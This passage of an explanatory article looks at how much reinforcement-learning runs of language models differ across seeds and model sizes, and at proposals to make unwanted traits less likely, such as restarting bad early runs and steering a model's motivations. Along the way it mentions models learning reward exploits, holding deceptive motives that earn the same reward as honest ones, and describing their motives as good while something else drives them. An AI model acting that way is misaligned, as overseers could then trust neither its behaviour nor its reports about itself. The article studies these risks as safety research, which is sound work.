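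The starting model may also affect how much runs differ. *PRIOR* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a vision-language model, with GRPO from two fine-tuned checkpoints, using three seeds for each. Final accuracy averaged 69.6% with a standard deviation of 0.19 points from one checkpoint, and 67.5% with a standard deviation of 1.08 points from the other. If the true spread were the same for both checkpoints, three runs from each would still produce a ratio of standard deviations this large, in either direction, about 6% of the time.

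Checking runs early and restarting the unpromising ones is still a proposal. Geodesic lists as an open question whether trainers could "rejection sample" early steps, restarting until a run begins well. The potential benefit is large. Suppose 20% of runs would develop an unwanted trait, and a check one-tenth of the way through flags 80% of those and 10% of the others. Restarting flagged runs with new seeds until they pass the check would lower the share of bad runs to about 5% and add only about 3% to the compute.

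Such a check may be hard to build. In the experiments of Bansal and colleagues, the two seeds from an early checkpoint ended very differently despite nearly identical training rewards, so the check would have to use tests separate from the training reward. An exploit can also be too rare to notice at that stage. Restarting from a late checkpoint won't help if the change that made the trait likely had already happened, as it had in the later samples of Lenski's citrate-using bacteria.

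Another proposal is to shape what the model explores. The post *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* distinguishes the actions a model tries from its motivations, which it defines as high-level internal features that persist across situations and influence behaviour. The post argues that motivations are easier to influence than actions, because an honest motivation and a deceptive one get the same reward if they lead to the same actions. Steering motivations need not keep the model from high rewards, so training puts less pressure on the model to evade the steering.

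Its suggestions include using prompts that change how the model understands its own actions, discarding rollouts that show unwanted motives, and limiting internal activity linked to particular personas. Each could fail. Supervised fine-tuning on filtered text can still teach a model the trait the filter was supposed to remove, and the effect of filtering in reinforcement learning is less clear. If the blocked behaviour earns much more reward, training may produce it despite limits on internal activity. A model could also learn to describe its motives as good while something else drives its behaviour.

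The post calls the existing evidence suggestive rather than decisive, since no result it cites cleanly separates the effect of motives from the effect of actions. The UK AI Security Institute's experiments with inoculation prompting don't settle the question either, because they used only one run per prompt. Researchers would need several runs with each method and several without it to find out whether it makes repeated runs more alike.

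### From small runs to a large one

Repeating full runs quickly becomes expensive. After releasing its first 32B reasoning model, the *Olmo 3* team continued its best reinforcement learning run for 21 days on 224 GPUs, which comes to about 113,000 GPU hours, or $226,000 at the report's price of $2 an hour. Ten such runs would cost $2.3 million, not far below the $2.75 million the report gives for the whole original model. In *Tulu 3*, the final reinforcement learning run took 520 GPU hours for the 8B model and about 11,800 for the 405B model, more than 22 times as many.

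Most of the repeat runs that developers report are of smaller models or shorter training stages. Ai2 released midtraining runs of its 1B OLMo 2 model under three seeds, which *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) uses as a reference. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) mentions one additional fine-tuning seed at the best learning rate. The Olmo 3 team repeated its 7B reinforcement learning run and got similar performance, but the second run used newer training software, so more than the seed had changed. Repeats are also limited in safety research. Most results in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) rest on a single model, because testing one model many times costs much less than training another.

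Small repeated runs can show that a setup can produce a trait, expose flaws in the grader, and show whether the reward consistently pushes training in one direction. They can't give the probability that the large run will develop the trait. If none of 30 small runs develops it, the upper bound of 9.5% applies only to the small setup, because the large run has a different starting model and often a different batch size and length.

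The spread between runs can change greatly with model size. For the fine-tuning seeds in Tulu 3, the standard deviation was about 0.13 points at 8B and 1.3 points at 70B, so a developer who repeated only the 8B run would have underestimated the spread at 70B by a factor of ten. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only five runs at one size and three at the other. However, the two sizes also used different learning rates, so model size may not be the only cause.

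Results can also fail to carry over between model families. In experiments by Mao and colleagues, some OLMo-2 runs trained with random rewards gained more than 45 points. None of their 32 random-reward runs on four checkpoints of SmolLM2, another open model, gained more than ten.

A short run can miss a rare exploit that a much longer run would almost certainly sample. A larger model may also be more or less likely to try the exploit, or be able to carry out exploits that a smaller model can't.

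Repeating the setup at several model sizes is more informative because it shows whether the share of runs with the trait rises or falls as models grow. A developer could also repeat only the beginning of the large run. Five repeats of its first tenth would take half the compute of a full run and would use the real starting model, reward and batch size, but they would miss anything that emerges later. The developer would still need to test the finished model, because even if 5% of runs are known to go wrong, this run could be one of them.
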